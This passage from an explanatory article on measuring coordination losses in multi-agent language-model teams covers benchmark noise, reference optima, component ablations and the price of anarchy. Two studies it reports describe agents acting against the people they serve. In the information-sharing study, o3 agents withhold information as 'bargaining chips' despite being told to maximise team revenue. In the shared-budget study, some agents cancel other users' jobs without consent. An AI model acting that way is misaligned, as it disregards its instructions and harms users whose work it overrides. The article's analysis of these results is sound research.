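| Summary minus no coordination | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Summary minus warnings | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

Making three comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by three. Across both runs, no difference was significant after correction. The 95% interval for the largest difference runs from −1 to +15 points, so the data are compatible with a spread of up to about 15 points between equivalent set-ups. The paper's abstract says that no comparison was significant in either run, but the 18-point difference was, with a corrected p-value of 0.012. That difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

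Much of the spread that the paper calls a noise floor is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the first run, the set-up without coordination and the one with warnings had different results on 32 of the 100 tasks. Each task adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so if the set-ups are equally good, the standard error is √(0.32/100), or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is then about 11 points either way, and four times as many tasks would halve it.

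The same reasoning gives the number of tasks needed to detect a real difference. These are the paper's figures for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, when the success rate is about half:

| True difference | Separate tasks for each set-up | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 each | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 each | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 each | 110 |
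| 20 points | 93 each | 61 |

The benchmark has only 114 tasks, so one pass through it can reliably detect a 15-point difference between two set-ups, but not a 10-point difference. Testing both set-ups on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed by about a third.

Normalising a score scales its margin of error by the same factor. Suppose a team scores 5 points above the baseline, with a margin of error of 11 points, and the optimum is 20 points above the baseline. The team has covered 25% of the distance from baseline to optimum, but the interval runs from −30% to 80%. Uncertainty about the optimum would widen the interval further.

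Of ten published coordination gains the paper lists, seven are below 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the first comparison in the table. These gains could still be real, because they come from other models and tasks, and the noise varies between them. In small tests of 30 tasks each, equivalent set-ups scored the same on airline requests but differed by up to 20 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the shop's requests. Anyone claiming a small gain therefore needs to repeat the runs on their own models and tasks.

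Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but still too much for one run per agent to reliably show a difference of one or two points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran single coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Runs still differed when the model's temperature was set to zero, which should remove the randomness in its choice of words. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then worded a sentence differently and searched different files, and only one fixed the bug. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Teams may well need more runs because their runs can diverge at more points.

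### When the best observed score stands in for the optimum

If nobody can compute the optimum, researchers often use the best score anyone has achieved instead. The best known policy may fall short of the true optimum, which makes the gap look too small. But its score is also likely to include some luck, which makes the gap look too large.

Suppose ten teams each have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the ten will be almost 58% on average. Measured against that score, a typical team has a gap of nearly 8 points, even though all ten teams are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the largest true value.

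Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that luck inflated the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, correcting for luck lowers the top score from 79.2%, shared by two of the 173 entries, to 78.3%. The correction makes little difference to the gap for a team at 40%, but it shrinks the gap for a team at 77% from 2.2 points to 1.3. This upward bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks.

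A similar error occurs when a researcher picks the best policy after seeing the results. In the two-bit game, each optimal joint policy wins 75% of the time on average and loses in only one of the four cases. Over 100 rounds, one case will usually come up less often than the others, and a policy chosen afterwards to lose only in that case would have won about 80 rounds. A team that played an optimal policy would then appear to have a gap of about 5 points. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) describes the general result that estimating both the score and the optimum from the same sample gives a gap that is never negative and is too large on average.

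The remedy is to choose the best policy on one set of episodes and score it on another. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that policy's expected reward, which is a lower bound on the optimum. It also helps to fix the reference before the experiment and give it a version number. When Rascoussier and colleagues updated 54 of their 212 reference values after the experiment, the scores changed but the rankings did not. If a team beats a fixed reference, its gap is negative, which means the reference was below the optimum.

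## Finding out why reward was lost, in one worked case

A coordination gap shows how much reward a team lost, but not which part of its behaviour caused the loss. One way to find out is to replace a single part with an ideal version and measure how much reward the team recovers. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this for eight language models on an information-sharing task in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the rules and the agents' prompt in full, so a reader can check both the optimum and the explanation for the lost reward.

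### The information-sharing task

Ten agents running the same model work for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as one department's budget or one region's market data, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks. A task requires four pieces picked at random from the 100, so an agent usually has to get at least three of them from teammates. A finished task earns $10,000, and a new one takes its place.

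The agents take turns in a random order each round. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks any number of times. A public directory lists who holds what. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task and doesn't affect the sender.

The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the system's overall revenue. But an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sharing neither raises nor lowers it. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the "instruction-utility gap". Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent gains nothing by refusing to share, so the instruction should be enough to make it share.

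The researchers wrote a reference policy they call "perfect play". Each agent requests every piece its current tasks require, sends every piece a teammate has requested, and submits each task once it has all four pieces. A request in one round leads to a submission in the next, so each agent should finish two tasks every two rounds, which makes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 for the team. In simulation the policy averaged 204, slightly more than 200 because copies of pieces spread through the team and agents sometimes already hold what a new task requires.

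The table gives each model's average over five runs.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of 204 | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 66% | 68% |
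| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77% | 11% |

A task is ready when the agent holds all four pieces. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it also counts truthful pieces that nobody requested.

OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between the models' scores and their positions in a public ranking, and they conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. Eight models are too few to support this conclusion, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 and a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The scores also mix willingness to share with skill at the task, two things the rest of the study tries to separate. All eight models date from 2025, and their ranking probably matters less now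 than the method.

### Checking the ceiling

Perfect play requests only the pieces that current tasks require, so most new tasks begin with another round of requests. A better plan is for every agent to send everything it holds to everyone else in round 1. From round 2 onwards, each agent has all 100 pieces and can submit both of its tasks every round:

10 agents × 2 tasks × 19 rounds = 380 tasks

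This figure is a calculation from the published rules and does not appear in the paper. It is a lower bound on the optimum, since agents who move late in round 1 could complete some tasks in that round (about five in total, on average). The optimum is at most 10 × 2 × 20 = 400, because an agent chooses all its actions for a round before it sees any replacement task. It therefore lies between 380 and 400, nearly twice the score of perfect play.

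The rules appear to permit the plan. The prompt sets no limit on actions, and a single action can send a whole list of pieces, so each agent would need only nine actions. It is less clear whether agents may send unrequested pieces, because the prompt describes sending information to "an agent who requested it". But the software evidently accepted them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 108% is possible only if its agents sent pieces that nobody had requested, which is how the researchers explain rates above 100%.

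Even if agents could send pieces only in reply to requests, they could request everything they lack in round 1 and have it all by the end of round 2. That would leave 18 rounds at two tasks per agent, or 360 tasks in total. The prompt allows agents to submit several tasks in one turn, although one formula in the paper allows each agent only one submission per round. That formula would cap the team at 200 tasks, which is fewer than perfect play scored.

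Any reference policy's score is a lower bound on the optimum, so the paper is wrong to treat 204 as a ceiling. Against 380, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share falls from 79% to 42%, o3's from 17% to 9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 6% to 3%. Every model's gap grows by 176 tasks, which takes Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 43 to 219. The models' ranking and the ratios between their scores stay the same. No team of ten scored above 204 in 20 rounds under any condition, so nothing in the results showed that the ceiling was too low.

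Perfect play is still a fair standard for a narrower purpose. The prompt steers agents towards a routine of requesting, replying and submitting, and a team that follows it without mistakes earns roughly 204. The agents had been told to maximise revenue, and the higher figure shows how much the team could have made.

### Automating one side of the exchange

To find out why the agents failed tasks, Yadav and colleagues had software handle half of the exchange. In one condition, the software requested every missing piece from every listed holder each round, and the agents only had to reply and submit. A team that still does badly with perfect requests is presumably failing to share. In the other condition, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to request and submit. Unwillingness to share can't affect the result here, so any remaining failures should be due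 to a lack of competence.

These are the scores as shares of 204:

| Model | Agents do everything | Software requests | Software replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
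| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 lost reward for opposite reasons. Flash's agents did well when software made their requests and badly when they made their own, even though every request got an answer, so they shared information when asked but were poor at asking for it. With o3, having software make the requests made almost no difference, but guaranteeing replies raised the score to 95%, so its agents could do the work but didn't give each other the information.

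The private notes of o3's agents support this reading. Every agent recorded its thoughts along with its actions, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding or bargaining. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The researchers were surprised by this market language because they saw no financial framing in the environment, but the prompt shows every agent's revenue in dollars, which may have encouraged it. They acknowledge that the notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

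Because the ceiling is low, the scores leave out a loss that all the models share. When software answers every request, an agent can request all the missing pieces in round 1 and soon submit two tasks every round, so at least 360 tasks are possible in this condition too. The best model, GPT-5 mini, completed 194. That is 95% of the paper's figure for perfect play, which the paper counts as near-optimal, but little more than half of 360. Its agents evidently didn't collect information in advance for future tasks.

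### Why perfect requests made o3-mini worse

Yadav and colleagues group o3-mini with o3 as a model that fails mainly by not sharing. It scored 50% when its agents did everything themselves, 17% with automated requests and 92% with automated replies. The last two scores seem to fit that explanation, but a reluctance to share that was there all along can't explain why automating requests cut the team's output by two-thirds, from 102.8 tasks to 35.0.

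The agents' behaviour doesn't suggest much reluctance either. At baseline they answered 95% of requests, but that figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 70.5% for the same set-up and score, perhaps using a different definition. Only 0.1% of the agents' notes contained phrases about deliberate withholding, though a search for fixed phrases can miss reasoning in other words. The notes come from runs that averaged 27 tasks, not 103, and the paper doesn't explain why. If anything, the lower average makes the notes stronger evidence against reluctance, since the agents hardly ever wrote about holding back even when the team was doing badly.

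When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them and submitted only 60.7% of its ready tasks, down from 95.4% at baseline. This drop in submissions matters because the researchers attribute any shortfall in this condition to withholding, delaying or altering information, although the agents still had to submit their own tasks.

To estimate roughly how these changes combine, suppose a task requires four replies and each arrives independently. The chance of getting all four falls from 0.946⁴, or 80%, to 0.765⁴, or 34%. Multiplying by the share of ready tasks submitted gives a 76% chance that a task is ready and submitted at baseline, and 21% with automated requests. This drop of nearly three-quarters is close to the observed two-thirds. The fall in replies alone would give a 57% drop, so it probably accounts for most of the loss, but failure to submit finished work also contributed.

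GPT-5 mini's results were stranger. When requests were automated, its agents answered 65% of them instead of 45%, but the team completed half as many tasks. The agents also submitted a smaller share of ready tasks, 70% instead of 95%.

It is unclear why the agents changed their behaviour. The software repeats its requests to every holder each round, and o3-mini's messages rose from roughly 450 to 800 per run, so the agents may have lost track of their own work. An agent may also attend less to its tasks when it doesn't write its own requests. Nobody has tested either explanation. A model's submission rate is evidently not fixed, since o3 submitted 45% of its ready tasks at baseline and all of them when software replied.

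For o3-mini, the two effects don't add up to the whole gap. Automating replies gained 85 tasks and automating requests lost 68, a net gain of 17, but the gap to perfect play is 101 tasks. No split of those 101 tasks between unwillingness and incompetence fits both experiments.

### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three changes to the set-up. The *protocol* added instructions to the prompt telling agents to request all the information they need, send information to agents who requested it, and submit each task as soon as they can. The *bonus* paid an agent $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for every piece of information it shared. The third change hid the other agents' revenues. The table shows the number of tasks completed.

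| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
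| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while the protocol raised it by 83%. This is expected if the agents can do the work but don't share. It doesn't prove that they were selfish, because the bonus presumably also counts towards the total revenue that the prompt told them to maximise, so sharing became worth more whether they were selfish or following the prompt.

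A plain-language summary on the conference's page for *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes two problems, each with its own fix: clear instructions for models that struggle to act, and a small reward for those that hold back. The other results fit this division less well. GPT-5 mini belongs to the second group according to the automation experiment, but it gained more from the protocol (99%) than from the bonus (75%). Of the three changes, the bonus helped o3-mini least, although the differences are within the margins of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose main weakness was asking, gained only 21% from instructions on how to ask, and that gain could be noise.

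One reason is that one of the protocol's three instructions is to share, so it doesn't target competence alone. The test of hidden scores is also hard to interpret. When the researchers hid the revenues, they also removed system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier thoughts, so they can't attribute the changes to the hidden revenues. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent loss of 15% is within the margin of error.

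Later researchers have rewarded sharing during training instead of during the task. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), each agent sees part of a table of ratings. A program works out how useful each piece of shared or requested information is and rewards the agent accordingly. The trained agents shared more private information and made better use of what teammates told them. Because the reward depends on usefulness, agents have less reason to send everything than they would if every piece earned the same reward. However, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026) still describes language-model agents as unreliable at combining what each of them knows.

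### Replacing one component at a time

The method is older than language-model agents. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied it to a program that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities in a photograph, another turns the list into candidate captions, and a third picks the best. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the program, and asked others to judge the final captions.

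| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Candidate captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The program's designers had expected the first component to matter most, but correcting the final choice helped more. Correcting only the activities in the list lowered the score slightly, to 57.1%. The second component sometimes couldn't produce a sensible sentence from an accurate but unusual activity. Improving one component can therefore make a system worse if the others can't handle its output, and something similar may have happened to o3-mini.

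*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) argues that when replacing a component changes nothing, the result should count as unresolved, since another component may be masking the improvement. The example is a simulated investment program (not a language model) in which one component guesses the state of the market, a second generates scenarios of future returns, and a third chooses the investments. Replacing the guess with the true market state made no detectable difference. But the second component reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between good times and crises, so it could not have made good use of even a perfect guess. By the same logic, the evidence that o3's agents were good at requesting is the 95% they scored when software replied, not their unchanged score when requests were automated.

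Alzahrani's study contains another supposed ceiling on reward that could be exceeded. Replacing the scenario generator recovered 121% of the gap to a reference policy that knew the true market state. The recovery could exceed 100% because the reference policy was not optimal.

Even when every replacement helps, the separate gains may not sum to the total gap. Automating requests gained Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.2 tasks and automating replies gained it 21.0. The sum, 62.2, exceeds its gap to perfect play of 43.0, so it counts some tasks twice. The sum falls short of the gap when a task fails unless two things both go right, because fixing either one alone recovers little. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, reached 30% with one side automated and 14% with the other.

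Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which one could make the replacements. With two components there are two orders, so the credit for requests is:

½ × [(requests automated − baseline) + (both automated − replies automated)]

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives ½ × [(202.2 − 161.0) + (204.0 − 182.0)] = 31.6 tasks. The same formula with the roles swapped gives 11.4 for replies, and the two sum to the 43.0. The split is approximate because the score with automated replies has a margin of error of 25 tasks.

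For o3-mini, the formula assigns a credit of 127.0 tasks to replies and −25.8 to requests, which add up to the gap of 101.2, as Shapley values always do. The negative credit still suggests that substituting perfect requests did more than remove a fault, and averaging can't show what else it did.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra component. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests every combination of replaced modules, such as planning and reasoning, within a single agent. Shah samples orders at random to save effort. In an artificial test where a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, this method assigned credit of 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost none to an irrelevant third step.

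Often there is no perfect version of a step to substitute, so Shah has the same model redo the step, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often the outcome changes. Redoing an early step also changes everything after it, so Shah looks for the last step where a new attempt still makes a detectable difference. It is much easier to have a language model read the record of a failed run and name the faulty step, but the best such method was right only about 14% of the time on a 2025 benchmark.

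To apply the method to a team, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. List every component of the team's behaviour that could lose reward, and build an ideal version of each that obeys the same rules.
2. Score the team as it is, with each component replaced alone, and with all of them replaced. If there are few components, score every combination.
3. Check in each condition that the agents handle the remaining components as they did before.
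4. Treat a gain as evidence of a loss at that point, no change as unresolved, and a fall as a sign that the replacement disturbed something else.
5. Compare the result with separate evidence, such as records of behaviour or the effect of a remedy.

Measuring each component directly makes the third step easier. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a game in which an agent gives something up to acquire information that only its partner can use. The paper records separately whether the agent acquires the information, whether it passes it on, whether the partner uses it, and how well the team does.

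The information-sharing task has three components (requesting, replying and submitting), and each can be automated or left to the agents, which makes eight combinations. Yadav and colleagues tested four: none automated, only requests, only replies, and all three. The most useful addition would be to automate requests and submissions, so that the agents only have to reply. If o3-mini still scored about 17%, its agents' failure to reply would be the cause. If it scored well above that, much of what the paper calls a failure to cooperate would be due to agents not submitting finished work.

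## Measuring agents whose interests differ

In most of the tasks so far, the agents shared a reward or had instructions to maximise the team's total. Agents that each pursue their own interest can lose reward even when all of them know everything relevant and none makes a mistake. Researchers measuring such a group must also decide how much each agent's reward counts, because the group's optimum is undefined until they do.

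### How self-interest alone produces a gap

Suppose 1,000 drivers must each take one of two roads from one town to another. The wide road always takes one minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it takes half a minute with 500 drivers and a full minute with all 1,000.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so each driver does best by taking it, whatever the others do. All 1,000 drivers take it and spend a total of 1,000 minutes travelling. If they split evenly, the total would be 500 × ½ + 500 × 1 = 750 minutes, the lowest possible, so the gap is 250 minutes.

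The even split doesn't last, because a driver who switches from the wide road to the narrow one saves 0.499 minutes. The switch also delays each of the 500 drivers already there by 0.001 minutes, or 0.5 minutes in total, but none of that delay falls on the driver who switched. Each further switch is worse for the group than the last. With 900 drivers on the narrow road, one more saves 0.099 minutes and delays the others by a total of 0.9 minutes.

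Better information wouldn't help these drivers, since they already know how both roads work. A toll on the narrow road would help if drivers disliked paying it as much as losing half a minute. With that toll and 500 drivers on each road, nobody would gain by switching.

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the optimal total cost, which here is 1,000/750, or 4/3. When the totals are rewards, the optimum is divided by the worst equilibrium instead. Either way, a value of 1 means that self-interest does not make the group worse off.

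A road network's price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver adds a negligible amount. Otherwise it can be much higher. If the narrow road's travel time rose with the eighth power of traffic, the optimum would put about 760 drivers on it, for a total of about 325 minutes. Self-interested drivers would still take 1,000 minutes in total, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.1. With only a few drivers, each of whom adds noticeably to the congestion, it can reach 2.5 even if travel times rise linearly. Teams of AI agents are usually small, so their price of anarchy may exceed 4/3.

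### Forced losses and bad equilibria

A game can have several equilibria, and the price of anarchy uses only the worst. The *price of stability* makes the same comparison with the best one. Together they split the loss in the worst equilibrium into two parts:

optimum − worst equilibrium =

(optimum − best equilibrium), the loss forced by incentives

\+ (best equilibrium − worst equilibrium), the loss from settling on a bad equilibrium

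Each of Tyran's two games, described at the start, is a clean example of one part. The game in which playing safe always earns 1 is a stag hunt, and the other is a prisoner's dilemma. In both, two agents who play safe earn a total of 2 out of a possible 4.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total | 4 | 4 |
| Total in the best equilibrium | 4 | 2 |
| Total in the worst equilibrium | 2 | 2 |
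| Price of stability | 1 | 2 |
| Price of anarchy | 2 | 2 |
| Loss forced by incentives | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from a bad equilibrium | 2 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, so once both agents do it, neither has a reason to switch. Closing the gap in the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the rewards or making agreements binding.

Incentives can also break up an arrangement that everyone has already joined. Suppose three companies could share a data link for $61 a month, split equally, or buy private links for $60, $30 and $20. Sharing is cheapest for the group, but each share is $20.33, so the company with the $20 option leaves. The other two then owe $30.50 each, so the one with the $30 option leaves. The last company would have to pay the full $61, so it buys its own link for $60. The three now pay $110 in total. This outcome is the only equilibrium, so the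 prices of anarchy and stability are both 110/61, or about 1.8.

Both prices depend on whether the agents expect to meet again. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. The best equilibrium is then optimal, so the price of stability falls to 1. A researcher who computes the price of stability from a single round would attribute to incentives a loss that the agents could have avoided.

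In an experiment, the achieved reward replaces the reward at the worst equilibrium in the formula. The last term can then be negative, because real agents sometimes do better than any equilibrium. For example, two agents who cooperate in a one-round dilemma have no gap, although the gap would be 2 if both acted in their own interest.

### Language models against the equilibrium

In August 2026, Sinishaw and colleagues tested how often this happens with language models, using the one-round games between identical models mentioned at the start. They showed each agent the payoffs, told it that its counterpart was the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. On the study's scale from −1 to 1, the worst symmetric equilibrium scores 0.

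The seven types of scored game gave each player two to ten options. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 on five of the seven. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 or more on four, but between 0.47 and 0.60 on the prisoner's dilemma and two others. The remaining 11 models were small and had downloadable weights. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 on the prisoner's dilemma, and larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

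A score above 0 means different things in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is at 0, so GPT-5.6 Luna recovered about half of the reward that equilibrium play would have lost. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is itself an equilibrium, so even a perfect score shows only that the agents settled on the better equilibrium. The paper's opening illustration has the same weakness. Two agents both choose option A and earn 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each in the equilibrium where both randomise, but both choosing A is also an equilibrium. "Beating Nash" on this scale therefore means doing better than the worst symmetric equilibrium, which is sometimes easy.

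The high scores may come from each copy reasoning that the other will think the same way. This helps when the agents need to make the same choice but can hurt when they need to make different ones. In games that reward both players for choosing different options, several of the small models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome.

Scores were also much lower with more agents. When the researchers put the small models into two teams of two or three, with three options each, nine of the 11 scored below equilibrium in nearly every type of game. They left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the cost, so it isn't clear whether stronger models have the same difficulty.

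### Adding up different agents' rewards

So far, we have calculated the gap from the plain sum of the agents' rewards. When agents want different things, the optimum can depend on how their rewards are combined. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, illustrates this with two people choosing between Bach and Stravinsky concerts. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

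Over many rounds, they could also alternate between the concerts, which earns them 3 and 1.5 per round on average. The table scores these three patterns by the sum of the two rewards, their product and the reward of the worse-off person. Each percentage is the share of the best achievable value.

| Pattern | Average rewards | Sum | Product | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 and 1 | 100% | 89% | 50% |
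| Alternate | 3 and 1.5 | 90% | 100% | 75% |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 80% | 89% | 100% |

Each pattern is optimal by only one of the three measures. Weighting the rewards can also change which pattern is optimal. If the second person's reward counts more than twice as much as the first's, always choosing Stravinsky has the highest weighted total. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because mutual cooperation is the best outcome by all three unweighted measures.

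The sum also requires rewards in comparable units. If the second person reported every reward on a scale ten times larger, the sums would be 14 for Bach and 22 for Stravinsky, and the optimum would switch from Bach to Stravinsky although nobody's preferences had changed. The worse-off measure would switch from Stravinsky to Bach. The product would still favour alternating. This makes the product attractive when agents serve different users and there is no obvious way to convert between their rewards.

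However, the researcher must also decide what each agent would get without an agreement, because the product multiplies the agents' gains over that amount. The table assumes that it is zero for both. If the first person could earn 1 without an agreement, the best plan would be to choose Bach three times out of four. An agent's outside options therefore affect its share, which may or may not be what the researcher wants.

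Agents that optimise different aggregates of their rewards can fail completely when paired. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the sum of rewards and others to avoid unequal outcomes. The agents also punished partners that departed from their preferred pattern. Two sum-maximisers trained together earned 3.97 and 1.01 per round, and two inequality-averse agents earned 2.00 each. Both pairs were almost perfect by their own standards, but a mixed pair earned 0.

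Flexible agents avoid this outcome but can be exploited. The researchers also let agents announce which patterns they would accept, then chose at random among those acceptable to both. Two flexible agents earned 3 and 1.5 on average. But if the first agent accepted only Bach, it earned 4 and its flexible partner earned 1.

It seems best to choose the aggregate before the experiment and publish every agent's reward alongside the gap, so that readers who prefer another aggregate can recompute the gap.

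### One agent per user, or one for everyone

People increasingly have their own AI agents, which then compete for shared resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what groups lose under this arrangement. In this study from autumn 2026, they compared three ways of serving the same users:

- a coordinator, which receives every user's request;
- a communicating team, with one agent per user and a way to exchange messages;
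- a silent team, with one agent per user and no messages.

They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four environments: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, leaving out the three with the code queue.

In the computing environment, between four and 16 researchers each have jobs to run overnight, and the token budget is too small to run them all. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 jobs that provide evidence for Monday's launch review. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, with the later ones less useful than the earlier ones. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a two-stage job that can wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens but have only 100 million.

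All the jobs start automatically, and together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Most of the jobs need 15 hours, so they would use up tokens and produce nothing. The group does well only if some agents give up their users' jobs early.

To score a run, the researchers assigned each job a value, weighted by its user's priority, and added up the values of the finished jobs. The optimum is the most valuable set of jobs that fits within the budget and a limit on tokens per minute. There are about 5 × 10²⁷ possible sets of the 92 jobs, but most jobs are interchangeable, so the researchers only had to check every combination of how many were finished for each user. Nadia can have 0 to 40 jobs finished, Viktor 0 to 10, Omar 0 to 40 and Rosa 0 to 2 stages, which makes 41 × 11 × 41 × 3 = 55,473 combinations, few enough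 for a computer to check almost instantly.

These are the average shares of the optimum for the two Claude models:

| | Coordinator | Communicating team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The communicating team achieved 47% of the coordinator's score with Opus 5 and 38% with Sonnet 5. The gap in percentage points was smaller for Sonnet 5 (20, against 34 for Opus 5), but only because Sonnet 5's coordinator scored so low.

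The researchers did not tell the agents the job values used in scoring. Users described only their deadlines and what would happen if a job didn't finish. The optimum is therefore what a planner who knew those values could achieve, so part of the coordinator's 36-point shortfall may be due to missing information.

The comparison between coordinator and team is more robust. Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. Opus 5's coordinator beat its team in all 22 usable scenarios with every set. Sonnet 5's coordinator beat its team in 20 of 25 scenarios with the original values and in 19 to 22 with nearly all the random sets.

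### Inactive agents and cancelled jobs

Larger teams did worse, and a smaller share of their agents ever acted. As teams grew from four agents to 16, that share fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Large teams' low scores were also associated with starting late and, especially, with spending tokens on jobs that never finished. Large and small teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause.

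The system let any agent stop any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. These counts rely on Sonnet 5's judgements of whether there had been consent, which the researchers did not check against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

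This behaviour could reduce the gap because the aggregate score counts the value of finished work. Stopping a low-priority job to free tokens for a valuable one raises the score, whether or not the job's owner agreed. A user whose agent lost its jobs to a stranger's agent would probably not call this good coordination, so anyone using a gap like this to compare models should also report how the agents treated each other's work.

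The most effective remedy was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only give advice. Both versions raised the score at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, even when the lead could only advise.

This suggests that conflicting interests did not make most of the loss in those teams unavoidable, because each agent still worked for its own user. It doesn't prove that a led team is better than a single agent, because the lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well. Provider errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs with the most effective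 kind of lead, so that result is less certain.

### Code, patients and dinner

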